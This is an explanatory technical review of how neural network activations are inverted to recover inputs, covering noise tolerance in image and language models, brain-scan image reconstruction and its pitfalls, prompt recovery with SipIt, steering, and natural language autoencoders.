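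## How much noise an activity can carry before the input is lost

Studies of dropout measure how far a chosen amount of noise moves the matching input. Onoo and colleagues instead increased the noise in steps and recorded the level at which the search stopped returning something close to the original. In the lower layers of one image classifier, the search still returned a close match for most photographs when the noise had more than ten times the variance of the activity.

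### Representation as what a readout can recover

Neuroscientists often treat a pattern of activity as representing whatever caused it. Onoo and colleagues object that this makes errors hard to describe. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, the rope caused the activity, but the person reports a snake. In a dream, there may be no outside cause.

Their own definition leaves out the cause. It relies on a *readout* π, which is any procedure that turns an activity h into a signal s, such as an image or a category:

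h represents s if and only if π(h) = s

An activity *misrepresents* if its readout differs from the true signal. In the rope example, the readout is the person's report. In the experiments, the readout is inversion, so an activity represents the input that inversion finds for it.

Many activities can represent the same input. In the two-unit network f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x)), the input that best matches an activity (r₁, r₂) is (r₁ + 2r₂)/5 whenever that is positive. The noise-free activity (1, 2) therefore represents 1, as do (3, 1), (5, 0) and every other point on the line r₁ + 2r₂ = 5. The activity (0.8, 1.6) represents 0.8, even though it is ten times closer to (1, 2) than (5, 0) is.

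*Representation size* is the largest distance from the noise-free activity at which the readout still returns the original input, within a small tolerance. Onoo and colleagues measure the distance between activities by correlation distance. They count a recovered image as successful if its pixels are within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original's. For text, they allow up to 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to be wrong.

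There need not be a radius within which every activity leads back to the input. In the two-unit network, moving the activity along the line r₁ + 2r₂ = 5 never changes the matching input, but even a small move along the reachable set does. Onoo and colleagues disturbed the activity in random directions, so the noise sizes they found describe tolerance to random noise. A much smaller disturbance could change the answer if it were chosen to imitate the activity of a slightly different photograph.

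### Ten levels of noise

The experiments used 64 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and 64 passages of web text of up to 256 tokens. Onoo and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise of equal variance σ² to every unit. They set the variance to produce a chosen correlation distance c from the noise-free activity:

σ² ≈ Var(h) · (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

Independent noise increases the variance of the noisy activity but leaves its covariance with the original unchanged, so the correlation between them falls to 1/√(1 + σ²/Var(h)), where Var(h) is the variance of the activity's values across the units. The table shows seven of the ten levels.

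| Correlation distance | Remaining correlation | Noise variance relative to activity variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,999 |

Equal steps in correlation distance therefore correspond to very different increases in noise. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 adds less than the activity variance to the noise variance, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 75 times the activity variance.

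The searches minimised the errors described earlier. For images, they used the deep image prior, an untrained generator. A search cannot move gradually from one word to another, so the text search gave every vocabulary token an adjustable weight at each position and fed the network the weighted mixture. At the end, it kept the token with the largest weight at each position.

Onoo and colleagues inverted all 16 convolutional layers of VGG19, an image classifier from 2014. They also inverted layers at each quarter of the depth in two families of image transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP. The language models they used were BERT and four sizes each of GPT-2 and OPT.

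### Images and texts that survive

In the lower layers of VGG19, the recovered image was within 0.1 of the original even with a disturbance of 0.7. Four other measures of image similarity showed the same trends. Recovery was also good from the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, and from the lower layers of CLIP when the search was stable.

The language models varied more. BERT and OPT-350m allowed almost perfect recovery from their lower layers at distances up to 0.7. Recovery from GPT-2 was less accurate, but still well above chance at most distances. Chance is close to zero because a random guess picks one of 50,257 tokens.

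In one passage about a snowboarding contest, recovered from BERT, the errors grow with noise and depth. The table gives the percentage of wrong tokens.

| Layer of BERT | No noise | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 96% |
| 6 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 100% |
| 9 | 15% | 6% | 28% | 100% |

At layer 9, the search made more mistakes without noise than with a little of it. Noise can't have caused the 15% error rate in the noiseless case, so part of the deeper layers' apparent limit probably comes from the search.

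Onoo and colleagues could not fully explain the differences between language models, which neither the number of units per token nor the vocabulary size predicted. One possible cause is that they used Var(h) to set the noise for every unit. Transformers often have a few units with far larger values than the rest, and these raise Var(h). Suppose 767 units have a variance of 1 and another has a value of 100. Var(h) is then about 14, so a nominal distance of 0.1 gives the ordinary units noise with more than three times their own variance. If GPT-2 has more extreme units than BERT, its text would be harder to recover at the same nominal distance even if its ordinary units were just as informative.

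### Why so much noise does so little damage

As with the residual, only the part of the noise that lies along the reachable set affects the matching input. This part is small if the layer has many more units than the input has directions in which it can vary.

Onoo and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 100 neurons that respond to a single number between 0 and 1. Each neuron responds most to a preferred value, and its response falls off along a bell-shaped curve as the input moves away from that value. As the input changes, the activity moves along a curve in a 100-dimensional space. They added noise to an activity, found the nearest noise-free activity, and checked which input produced it. Noisy activities across a broad region led back to the original input.

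To estimate the size of this effect, suppose every response peaks at 1 and has a width (standard deviation) of 0.1, and the ends of the input range join to form a ring. At a correlation distance of 0.7, the noise at each neuron has a standard deviation of 1.08, which exceeds the neuron's peak response, yet the recovered input is typically wrong by only about 0.04. The noise is spread evenly over 100 directions, and only one of them runs along the curve, so about 99% of the noise energy has little effect. In roughly 1% of runs, though, the noise makes a distant part of the curve the nearest to the noisy activity, and the recovered input is completely wrong.

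A photograph can vary in many directions, but the early layers of VGG19 are much larger than the input. The input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, and the first layer has 3,211,264 units, about 21 per pixel value. Onoo and colleagues found that layers with more units generally had larger representation sizes, although the trend weakened in the higher layers.

### How much the prior contributes

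The deep image prior could also explain the recoveries, because it reproduces natural images more readily than noise. To test this, Onoo and colleagues repeated the VGG19 inversions without the prior, adjusting pixels directly from a random start, and report that their findings hold. They also kept the prior but removed VGG19, adding noise to the photograph itself and fitting the generator to the noisy pixels. This gave a representation size of 0.32, compared with 0.81 for the first layer of VGG19. They conclude that the prior alone cannot explain the sizes in the lower and middle layers.

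That is correct, but the prior may still account for a large share. Without the network or the prior, the search would return the noisy photograph, so the size would be 0.1, the same as the tolerance. In terms of variance, raising the size from 0.1 to 0.32 means tolerating about five times as much noise.

The combined effect of the prior and the number of units can be roughly estimated by assuming that a layer is linear and responds equally strongly to every change in the image. The noise the layer can tolerate, relative to its activity, is then the noise a photograph can tolerate multiplied by the number of units per pixel value. The table compares this estimate with the noise levels Onoo and colleagues measured at the start of each of VGG19's five blocks of layers.

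| Layer | Units per pixel value | Estimate without prior | Estimate with prior | Measured with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 21.3 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| conv2_1 | 10.7 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| conv3_1 | 5.3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| conv4_1 | 2.7 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| conv5_1 | 0.67 | – | – | 0.11 |

The estimate uses nothing about VGG19 except the number of units, yet for the first three blocks it comes within 0.1 of the measured size. So a large size in an early layer is mostly to be expected from a wide layer and a good prior, and is little evidence that training made the representation robust. In the fourth block, the measured size falls below the estimate, probably because the network by then responds weakly to many details of the image. The fifth block has fewer units than the image has pixel values, so even a noise-free activity leaves the image undetermined along many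 directions.

### Noise images and misclassified photographs

Onoo and colleagues also measured representation sizes for four images made of random pixel values. The size was zero in every layer. They take this as a sign that representation size reflects the nature of an image and how well the model has learned to handle it.

A simpler explanation is that the search may fail on noise images because of the generator used as the prior, however much the layer records about them. Without a prior, the estimate would be the same for noise images as for photographs, about 0.59 in the first layer. Fitting the generator directly to the four noise images would test this explanation. If it can't reproduce them in 10,000 steps, the zeros are due to the generator. Inverting their activities by adjusting pixels would then show what VGG19 itself retains.

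A third-party summary of the 2026 conference version of the paper by Onoo and colleagues describes a control using a VGG19 with random weights. The difference between photographs and noise images partly persisted in that network, so training cannot be its only cause. The sizes in the middle and higher layers were larger in the trained network, which is better evidence that training matters in those layers.

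Another experiment compared eight photographs that VGG19 classified correctly with eight whose correct label was not among its top five labels. The correctly classified ones had larger sizes, especially in later layers. Sixteen photographs are very few for this comparison. Sizes at conv4_1 varied by about ±0.30 among the 64 photographs in the main experiment, so the averages of two random groups of eight would typically differ by about 0.15. Photographs with one clear object on a plain background may also be easier for VGG19 to classify and for the generator to reproduce. Measuring the same 16 photographs without the network would show whether the generator already reproduces the correctly classified ones more easily.

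### Recoverable information and used information

Even if inversion recovers a photograph perfectly, the network may not use the details. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call a neural response *sensitive* to a feature if one can infer the feature from the response, and *functional* if the brain uses the response downstream. In their example, activity that represents the ripeness of an apple spills over into a neighbouring brain area. An experimenter could infer ripeness from that area too, even though the area plays no part in deciding whether to eat the apple.

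Recovering an input by inversion is evidence that the layer's activity is sensitive to that input. The search can take 10,000 steps and use every unit in the layer to average out the noise, while the next layer receives the noisy activity once and applies fixed weights. The same noise can therefore affect the rest of the network much more than it affects the inversion. In the two-unit network, inversion returns the same input, 1, for the noise-free activity (1, 2) and for the noisy activities (3, 1) and (5, 0). If a third unit computed ReLU(2h₁ − h₂) from these activities, it would output 0, 5 and 10 respectively.

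The abstract of the conference version by Onoo and colleagues emphasizes downstream functions more than the earlier abstract did. Their definition allows this, because the readout could be the rest of the network instead of inversion. One would pass each noisy activity through the remaining layers and record the largest disturbance at which the label stays the same. If inversion still recovered the photograph after the label had changed, the activity would contain information that the classifier did not use.

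### Inverting activities predicted from brain scans

Researchers had already used inversion on very noisy targets to reconstruct what people see. Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019, *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*) scanned three people as they viewed each of 1,200 photographs five times. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. For every unit in VGG19, the researchers trained a linear model to predict the unit's activity from the scan, using at most 500 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue).

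They then scanned the same people looking at new images and predicted VGG19's activities from the scans. Finally, they searched for an image that would produce those activities, minimising the squared error over several layers at once. To reduce noise, they averaged the scans from repeated viewings of each test image, with 24 viewings of each photograph.

A reconstruction's score is how often it was more similar to the true image than to another test image, so chance is 50%. Similarity was measured by the correlation between pixels or judged by human raters.

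| What the participants saw or imagined | Generator trained on natural images | Correct by pixel correlation | Correct by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Yes | 76.1% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | No | 79.7% | 96.0% |
| Coloured shapes | No | 70.5% | 91.0% |
| Letters | No | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Imagined shapes | No | 51.9% | 83.2% |

The shapes and letters are the most convincing cases because VGG19, which Shen and colleagues did not retrain, and their linear models had both learned only from photographs. The search reconstructed imagined photographs poorly. When it used VGG19's true activities instead of the predicted ones, it reproduced the original images almost completely, so most of the error came from predicting activities from the scans.

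Onoo and colleagues suggest that this may work because the representations are large, and that networks with even larger representations might give better reconstructions. The idea is plausible, but their noise was independent across units. In predictions from brain scans, the errors are correlated, because noise in one voxel affects every unit whose prediction uses that voxel. The errors can therefore vary in no more directions than there are voxels, far fewer than the 3.2 million units of VGG19's first layer. If many of those directions lie along the reachable set, the search will turn the errors into changes in the image instead of leaving them in the residual.

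Some errors in the 2019 reconstructions were of this kind. Light and dark areas were often reversed, probably because fMRI signals carry little information about absolute brightness. A reversed image has its own noise-free activity in VGG19, so a wide layer doesn't help the search avoid this mistake. A fairer test of whether representation size matters for brain decoding would add errors copied from real fMRI predictions, instead of Gaussian noise, to VGG19's activities.

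### When the generator supplies the picture

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, identify a further restriction on the predictions. If a linear model predicts every unit from the same voxels, each predicted activity y is a weighted sum of the activities in the training set:

y = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the activities for the N training images, and the weights m₁ to m_N depend on the new scan. Whatever the person sees, the prediction is a mixture of these training activities. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. It is worst when the training images fall into a few groups of similar images. Choosing different voxels for different units, as in the 2019 study, weakens the restriction. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) analyses how such sparse connections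 between voxels and units make it possible to reconstruct unfamiliar images from little data.

A powerful generator can turn a poor prediction into a realistic picture, which hides the problem. Shirakawa and colleagues tested two methods that predict features of image captions from brain scans and pass them to a diffusion model. Both did well on a popular dataset whose images form only about 40 groups and whose training and test images overlap heavily. On the data from the 2019 study, which avoids such overlap, the pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate, even for simple shapes.

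They then shuffled the brain data so that it contained no information about individual images. One of the methods had originally generated five pictures per scan and kept the one most similar to the true image. The method also produced convincing pictures from the shuffled scans when they used the same selection.

Common scores can miss this kind of failure. Suppose the test images fall equally into two categories, and a method always identifies the category but nothing else. It will always pick the correct image over one from the other category, but only half the time over one from the same category. Its score will be 75%, close to the pixel scores for photographs in the 2019 study. Such a score alone is weak evidence of detailed reconstruction, which is another reason to give more weight to the results for shapes and letters.

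*Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a study of imagined pictures, which scored its images using features that the search had optimised. When Shirakawa and colleagues inverted only CLIP features, the images scored about 75% by CLIP features but close to chance by pixel correlation.

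The critics have an interest in the outcome, since Yukiyasu Kamitani helped develop the 2019 method and co-wrote both critiques and the work on representation size. But the evidence from the shuffled scans does not depend on which method one prefers. Neither does a simple check that Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025) recommend in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, which is to give the generator the true activities instead of the predicted ones and see whether it returns the original image. The two caption-based methods failed this check, producing pictures with similar content but a different appearance.

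The same check shows how much a prior can add to an inversion of VGG19. Shirakawa and colleagues recovered images reasonably well up to about the 11th of its 19 layers by adjusting pixels alone. An untrained generator extended this to about the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to about the 15th. The activities were noise-free in all three cases, so the four extra layers came entirely from the priors.

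A prior can also pass this check and still supply details that the brain data do not contain. *BrainBits* (2024) tests for this by restricting how much of the brain signal reaches the generator and measuring how the reconstructions change. If they barely get worse, most of their quality comes from something other than the brain signal. To test particular details, one can compare images reconstructed from brain activity with images reconstructed from the network's own response to the same input. Kamitani and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people viewed patterns that create the illusion of lines. The lines appeared in the reconstructions from brain activity but not in those from the network's response, so the generator had not simply added them.

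## Activities of language models, where inputs are text

Words cannot change in small steps as pixel brightness can, because language models split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its *embedding*. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Its layers can process any list of 768 numbers, so gradient descent can adjust an embedding gradually, but almost none of the intermediate lists match a token's embedding.

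This changes the reachable set. Images trace out a continuous surface of activities, whereas prompts up to a given length are finite in number, so their activities are isolated points. (The earlier proof that some transformer blocks can produce every output lets the embeddings take any value.)

Weak noise therefore usually shifts x̂ a little when the input is an image, but leaves it exactly equal to the original prompt when the input is text. The recovered prompt changes only when the noise brings the activity closer to that of another prompt, and then at least one whole token changes. A hundred runs with weak noise would typically all return the original prompt, so there would be no spread to measure. One can still increase the noise until the recovered prompt changes, as Onoo and colleagues did.

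### From embeddings back to tokens

The obvious method is to run the usual search on the embeddings and then round each one to the nearest token. This can return the wrong token. Suppose a layer computes f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.1x₂) from a token's embedding, and the noisy activity is r = (0.2, 0.05). The search finds a perfect match at (0.2, 0.5), which is not a token. The vocabulary has two tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Distance from (0.2, 0.5) | Activity | Squared error |
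|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.94 | (1, 0) | 0.64 |
| dog | (0, 3) | 2.51 | (0, 0.3) | 0.10 |

Rounding returns "cat", although "dog" fits six times better. The layer responds weakly to the second number, so embeddings that are far apart can produce activities that are close together.

Onoo and colleagues used weighted mixtures of tokens, which can avoid this problem. Here the best mixture is about 25% "cat" and 75% "dog", so keeping the token with the larger weight gives the right answer. But a mixture can fit much better than any single token. For r = (0.5, 0.15), an equal mixture of the two tokens matches exactly, while either token alone leaves an error of 0.27.

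HardPrompts, a 2023 method, rounds embeddings to the nearest real tokens during the search instead of at the end. It computes each gradient at the rounded embeddings and applies it to the unrounded ones, so it always measures the error on a prompt that someone could type.

A third approach searches for one token at a time. In decoder-only models such as GPT-2, the activity at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The search can therefore test each candidate for the first token against the first activity alone. Once it finds that token, it tests candidates for the second token against the second activity, and so on. For 20 tokens, this takes at most about a million tests, while there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

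### Why different prompts have different activities

Searching token by token could go wrong if two tokens produced the same activity. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a decoder-only model with randomly initialised weights, different prompts almost surely produce different activities at their last token, and that training preserves this.

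For two prompts s and s′, the proof treats the squared distance between their last activities as a function of the weights θ:

g(θ) = |f(s; θ) − f(s′; θ)|²

1. This function is *real-analytic*, which means that near any point a power series reproduces it exactly. Attention, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GeLU have this property, and so do combinations of them.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
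3. Some weights separate the two prompts, so g is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off the blocks so that only the token and position embeddings remain. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information about the first differing token to the end.
4. Random weights from a continuous distribution therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the same weights almost surely separate them all.
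5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend regions of possible weights, but apart from exceptional cases with no volume, it cannot flatten them. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

A model with one weight, θ, shows why smoothness matters. If two prompts produce the activities θ² and 2θ, the activities are equal only when θ is 0 or 2, and a random weight almost surely has neither value. But if the prompts produce ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ), both activities are zero whenever θ is negative. The theorem therefore does not cover models with ReLU units, such as the OPT models that Onoo and colleagues inverted.

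The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. If GPT-2 Small stores its last activity as 768 numbers of 16 bits each, that activity can take at most about 10³⁶⁹⁹ values. There are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of 1,024 tokens, the longest it accepts, so some of them must produce the same last activity. Such collisions may never turn up in practice, but they mean that the last activity of a real model is not strictly "lossless".

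Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts and found none in about five billion comparisons for each layer they examined. They counted two activities as colliding if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last activities was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last layer. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

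### SipIt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the token-by-token search into an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the model's weights and the activity at every position of one layer. In principle, the activity at the last position alone identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient search from that activity to future work.

At each position, SipIt does the following:

1. Place an adjustable embedding after the tokens already recovered, and run the model up to the chosen layer.
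2. Compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to that embedding, and take a step.
3. Choose the untried token whose embedding is closest to the result.
4. Run the model with that real token in place. If its activity lies within a small distance ε of the target, accept the token and move to the next position.
5. Otherwise, cross the token off and return to step 1.

SipIt uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try first. A bad gradient slows the search but cannot make SipIt accept a wrong token, because step 4 checks the token itself. This check also avoids the rounding problem in the "cat" and "dog" example.

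The main test used 100 prompts of 20 tokens and GPT-2 Small. Ninety were meaningful sentences and ten were random sequences.

| Method | Average time per prompt | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| HardPrompts | 6,133 seconds | 0% |
| Token by token, random order | 3,890 seconds | 100% |
| SipIt | 28 seconds | 100% |

The random-order search succeeded without a gradient, so exact recovery comes from testing one token at a time. The gradient makes the search about 140 times faster. The comparison with HardPrompts is less informative because HardPrompts was designed to find prompts that work well with images, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to replace its objective with the squared error.

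SipIt also recovered every prompt in a test with 150 sequences of 100 tokens. Recovery took an average of 107 seconds for random sequences, 129 for Wikipedia text and 146 for text from GPT-2's training data. Recovery therefore does not depend on the text being fluent, whereas the image searches of Onoo and colleagues failed completely on random pixels.

Nikolaou and colleagues then tried models with *quantised* weights, which use only four bits per number. They inverted 50 prompts of ten tokens:

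| Model | Vocabulary | Share of vocabulary tried | Time | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.19% | 112 seconds | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,255 | 0.21% | 549 seconds | 100% |

The paper presents this result as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, but whether it is depends on which model checked the candidate tokens. If the quantised model both produced the activities and checked the candidates, the true token matched exactly and the test involved no noise. A harder test would take the activities from the quantised model and check the candidates with the original model.

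### How much noise the guarantee allows

SipIt's guarantee for noisy activities depends on the *margin* Δ, the smallest distance between the activities of any two candidate tokens after the same prefix. If the noise at each position is shorter than ε, and ε is less than Δ/2, only the true token passes the check.

The margin can be small compared with realistic noise. For 1,000 possible next tokens in GPT-2 Small, it averaged 1.85 in the first layer and 4.64 in the last. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s at each of 768 units has a typical length of about 28s, so even in the last layer the guarantee holds only up to about s = 0.08. The margin would be smaller over the full vocabulary.

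This guarantee holds even if the noise points in the worst direction, but random noise mostly points in other directions. At s = 0.5, the noise is six times longer than the guarantee allows. Yet if one tries all the tokens and picks the closest, instead of accepting the first within ε, the noise would make a wrong token at distance 4.64 closer than the true one only about twice in a million runs. The same effect let Onoo and colleagues recover text from very noisy activities.

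One wrong token can still spoil the rest of the search, because all later tests use the recovered tokens as the prefix. Keeping several candidate prefixes would reduce this risk but require more computation.

### Activities that no prompt produces

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that no two prompts produce the same activity, but their theorem does not guarantee that every activity has a prompt that produces it. For example, if the only two tokens in a vocabulary produce the activities 1 and 2, neither produces 1.4.

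*Steering* creates activities of this kind by adding a fixed vector to a model's activity at every position to change its behaviour. Mishra and colleagues extended the real-analytic argument to such activities in three steps:

- **Random vectors.** If the vector comes from a continuous distribution, the altered activity almost surely matches no prompt.
- **Vectors computed from the model.** A common steering vector is the difference between the model's average activities on two sets of prompts. Such a vector depends on the weights, so one cannot treat it as independent of them, but the altered activity still almost surely matches no prompt.
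- **Vectors chosen to cause a match.** Subtracting one prompt's activity from another's gives a vector that turns the first into the second. The match almost surely fails at the next position.

For the second theorem, Mishra and colleagues require each set to contain at least two prompts, with some variety in their lengths and tokens. If each set contained a single prompt, the difference could be exactly the vector that turns one activity into the other.

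They also ran SipIt on activities altered with two steering vectors, using ten prompts for each vector. The activities came from three models with between 0.5 and about 1 billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. SipIt recovered the prompts from the unaltered activities, but failed at the first token on all the altered ones.

They then picked the closest token at each position, however far away it was. In most cases this recovered the original prompt, and in the rest only a few tokens were wrong. When they ran the recovered prompts without steering, the models behaved normally.

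Mishra and colleagues call this surprising, but high-dimensional geometry makes it plausible. Let a be the activity of the true token, b that of another token, and v the added vector. The other token becomes the closer one only if

v · (b − a) > ½|b − a|²

so only the part of v that points from a towards b matters. If a = (0, 0), b = (2, 0) and v = (0.5, 10), the vector is five times as long as the distance between the two activities, but the true token is still closer. With hundreds of units, a steering vector is likely to be nearly perpendicular to most differences between tokens.

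In such cases the matching input is the original prompt, and the residual contains the entire change made by steering. Someone who looked only at the recovered text would conclude that steering had no effect, although it changed the model's behaviour.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in their argument, that an activity with no exact match may still have a close one. Like steering, adding a random vector of length 10⁻⁹ would almost surely produce an activity that no prompt reproduces, yet the original prompt's activity would be within 10⁻⁹ of it. The theorems therefore cannot show that ordinary prompts are unable to produce steered behaviour.

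The experiment is more informative about close matches, because it compared the first altered activity with the activity of every possible first token and found none nearby. But it covered only prompts of the same length as the original, aligned with it position by position, and a longer prompt could come closer. To judge whether a match is close enough, one could compare the model's next-token probabilities under the altered activity and under the best-matching prompt.

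### Sampling prompts with similar activities

If every prompt has its own activity, then every activity identifies the whole prompt. This is not very helpful for finding out what a particular part of a model passes on. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore look for all inputs whose activities are close to the target z:

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

D is a measure of distance, such as the Euclidean distance divided by the length of z, and ε is often 0.1. The activity contains the information that all inputs in this set share, while details that vary freely among them have little effect on the activity.

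The set of matching inputs is usually too large to list. Huang and colleagues train a second language model, the decoder, to generate inputs from an activity. They add noise to the activity and make the decoder's output more random to get varied samples. They then run each sample through the original model and measure how far its activity is from the target, which detects any wrong inputs the decoder generates.

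One test used a small transformer trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, because v appears eight times before the bar. For a prompt with three g's, an activity early in the first layer was close to the activities for prompts with three or four g's. After the layer's feedforward block, only prompts with three g's remained close. In the second layer, prompts with three c's or three m's were also close, so the model had kept the count and largely discarded the letter.

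The samples showed that a model that adds three-digit numbers did not reliably carry from the ones to the hundreds, as 345 + 455 requires, and this explained all its mistakes. Huang and colleagues also examined 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small whose functions were already known from other methods, and reached a different interpretation for only three.

The choices of ε and decoder can affect the conclusions. Huang and colleagues vary ε until the samples show a coherent concept, which makes it easier to find one. For a noisy activity, setting ε from the size of the noise would be better. The decoder may also miss whole groups of matching inputs, which would make the activity seem to contain more information than it does. Huang and colleagues check for this by listing all inputs in one task and constructing counterexamples in others.

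Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, replace the sharp boundary with a gradual one. They give each input a probability

P(x; z) ∝ k(d(f(x), z)/ε)

in which the function k falls as the distance d grows. With k(u) = exp(−u²), an input at distance ε/2 gets a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 2ε gets 0.02. (These weights also depend on how common each input is in the task.) Their decoder produced fewer unusable samples. On GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the average share outside the boundary fell from 10.2% to 3.5%, although for the worst head it was still 31.7%.

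They also measure how often a sampled input shares a chosen feature with the original. In Gemma-2-2B, the prompts gave examples of a translation task followed by a new word. The task became detectable in the attention outputs around layer 13, and the new word only from about layer 16. These rates need to be compared with chance, because if two tasks are equally common, inputs sampled from an activity with no information would still match the original's task 50% of the time.

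Luo and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 7 billion weights, but it works reliably only for inputs of a few tens of tokens. Both methods also draw on a narrow set of inputs for each task, so they cannot show when an activity would match an entirely different kind of text.

### Putting activities into words

A description of an activity can be easier to use than a set of samples. Patchscopes inserts an activity into a language model's processing and has the model complete a sentence about it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activities. Neither method needs to find a prompt that reproduces the activity.

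The describing model may answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activity. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested this by asking the methods questions such as which currency a country uses, and comparing their answers with those of a model given only the original text. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the text-only model both answered 64% correctly on average, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model answered 68% correctly, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

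They then trained a model to turn activities back into text and asked the questions about that text. This did about as well as LIT on most tasks. So a good description of an activity may show only that the activity contains the prompt, and inversion can show that more directly.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained a target model on invented attributes of invented people. The describing models had not been trained on these facts, and both methods scored zero on all six attributes. When the researchers instead trained the describing model on the facts, it gave answers it had learned in its own training, although the target model had not been trained on them.

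This is good evidence that descriptions can come from the wrong model, but the scores are harder to interpret. A describing model may struggle to produce an invented word it has never seen, even if the activity contains it. In the reversed test, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would score at least about 10%, and LIT scored between 12% and 45%.

*Natural language autoencoders* use reconstruction to discipline the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activity h in a text z and another to calculate an activity from that text alone. Together, the models minimise the average of

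|h − AR(z)|²

where AR is the second model. This resembles the search for a matching input, with a description in place of the input. Since gradients cannot pass through the choice of words, the first model learns by reinforcement, which rewards descriptions that lead to a small error. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activities.

A description of an activity is not an input that matches it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the second model produces its internal state by reading a fixed prompt that contains the description. The second model therefore needs a learned conversion from that state to the target activity. The original model might produce a very different activity if it read the description directly.

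The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements recurring at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual statement was true.

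They also tested whether a description was connected to what the model did next. Just before the second line of a rhyme, a description mentioned "rabbit". They replaced this with "mouse" and changed related words too, then converted both versions into activities and added the difference to the model's own activity. When this change was strong enough, about half of the attempts succeeded, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

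*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) partly answers the objection that descriptions only repeat the prompt. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B had to identify a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activities than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore provided information that the model did not report from the text. But the describing model may have learned to infer such traits during its training, so this result does not settle which model's knowledge the descriptions express.

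*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on one model explains almost as much variance in the activities of lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. But light fine-tuning may leave most of an activity unchanged, so explained variance can stay high even if the descriptions miss what the new model has learned. The test with invented people would complement this measure.

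The starting point matters for descriptions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of the text, because the reconstruction error alone does not require descriptions to be readable or true. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested starting with implausible descriptions, such as ones saying that a baking recipe is about dogs. Further training raised their plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7%. For an autoencoder that started with plausible descriptions, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6%. If larger models behave the same way, much of the descriptions' plausibility comes from the initial summaries, and optimising the reconstruction can reduce it.

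## Checking what an inversion says about the network

An input can match an activity closely and still give the wrong idea of what the network does. Suppose the matching inputs for a photograph of a dog all keep the original background. Saying that the layer "represents the background" could then mean any of these:

- The activity *contains* the background, so someone who had only the activity could work out what the background was.
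- The layer is *sensitive* to the background, so changing it changes the activity by a lot compared with the noise.
- Later layers *use* the background, so changing the part of the activity that carries it changes the output.

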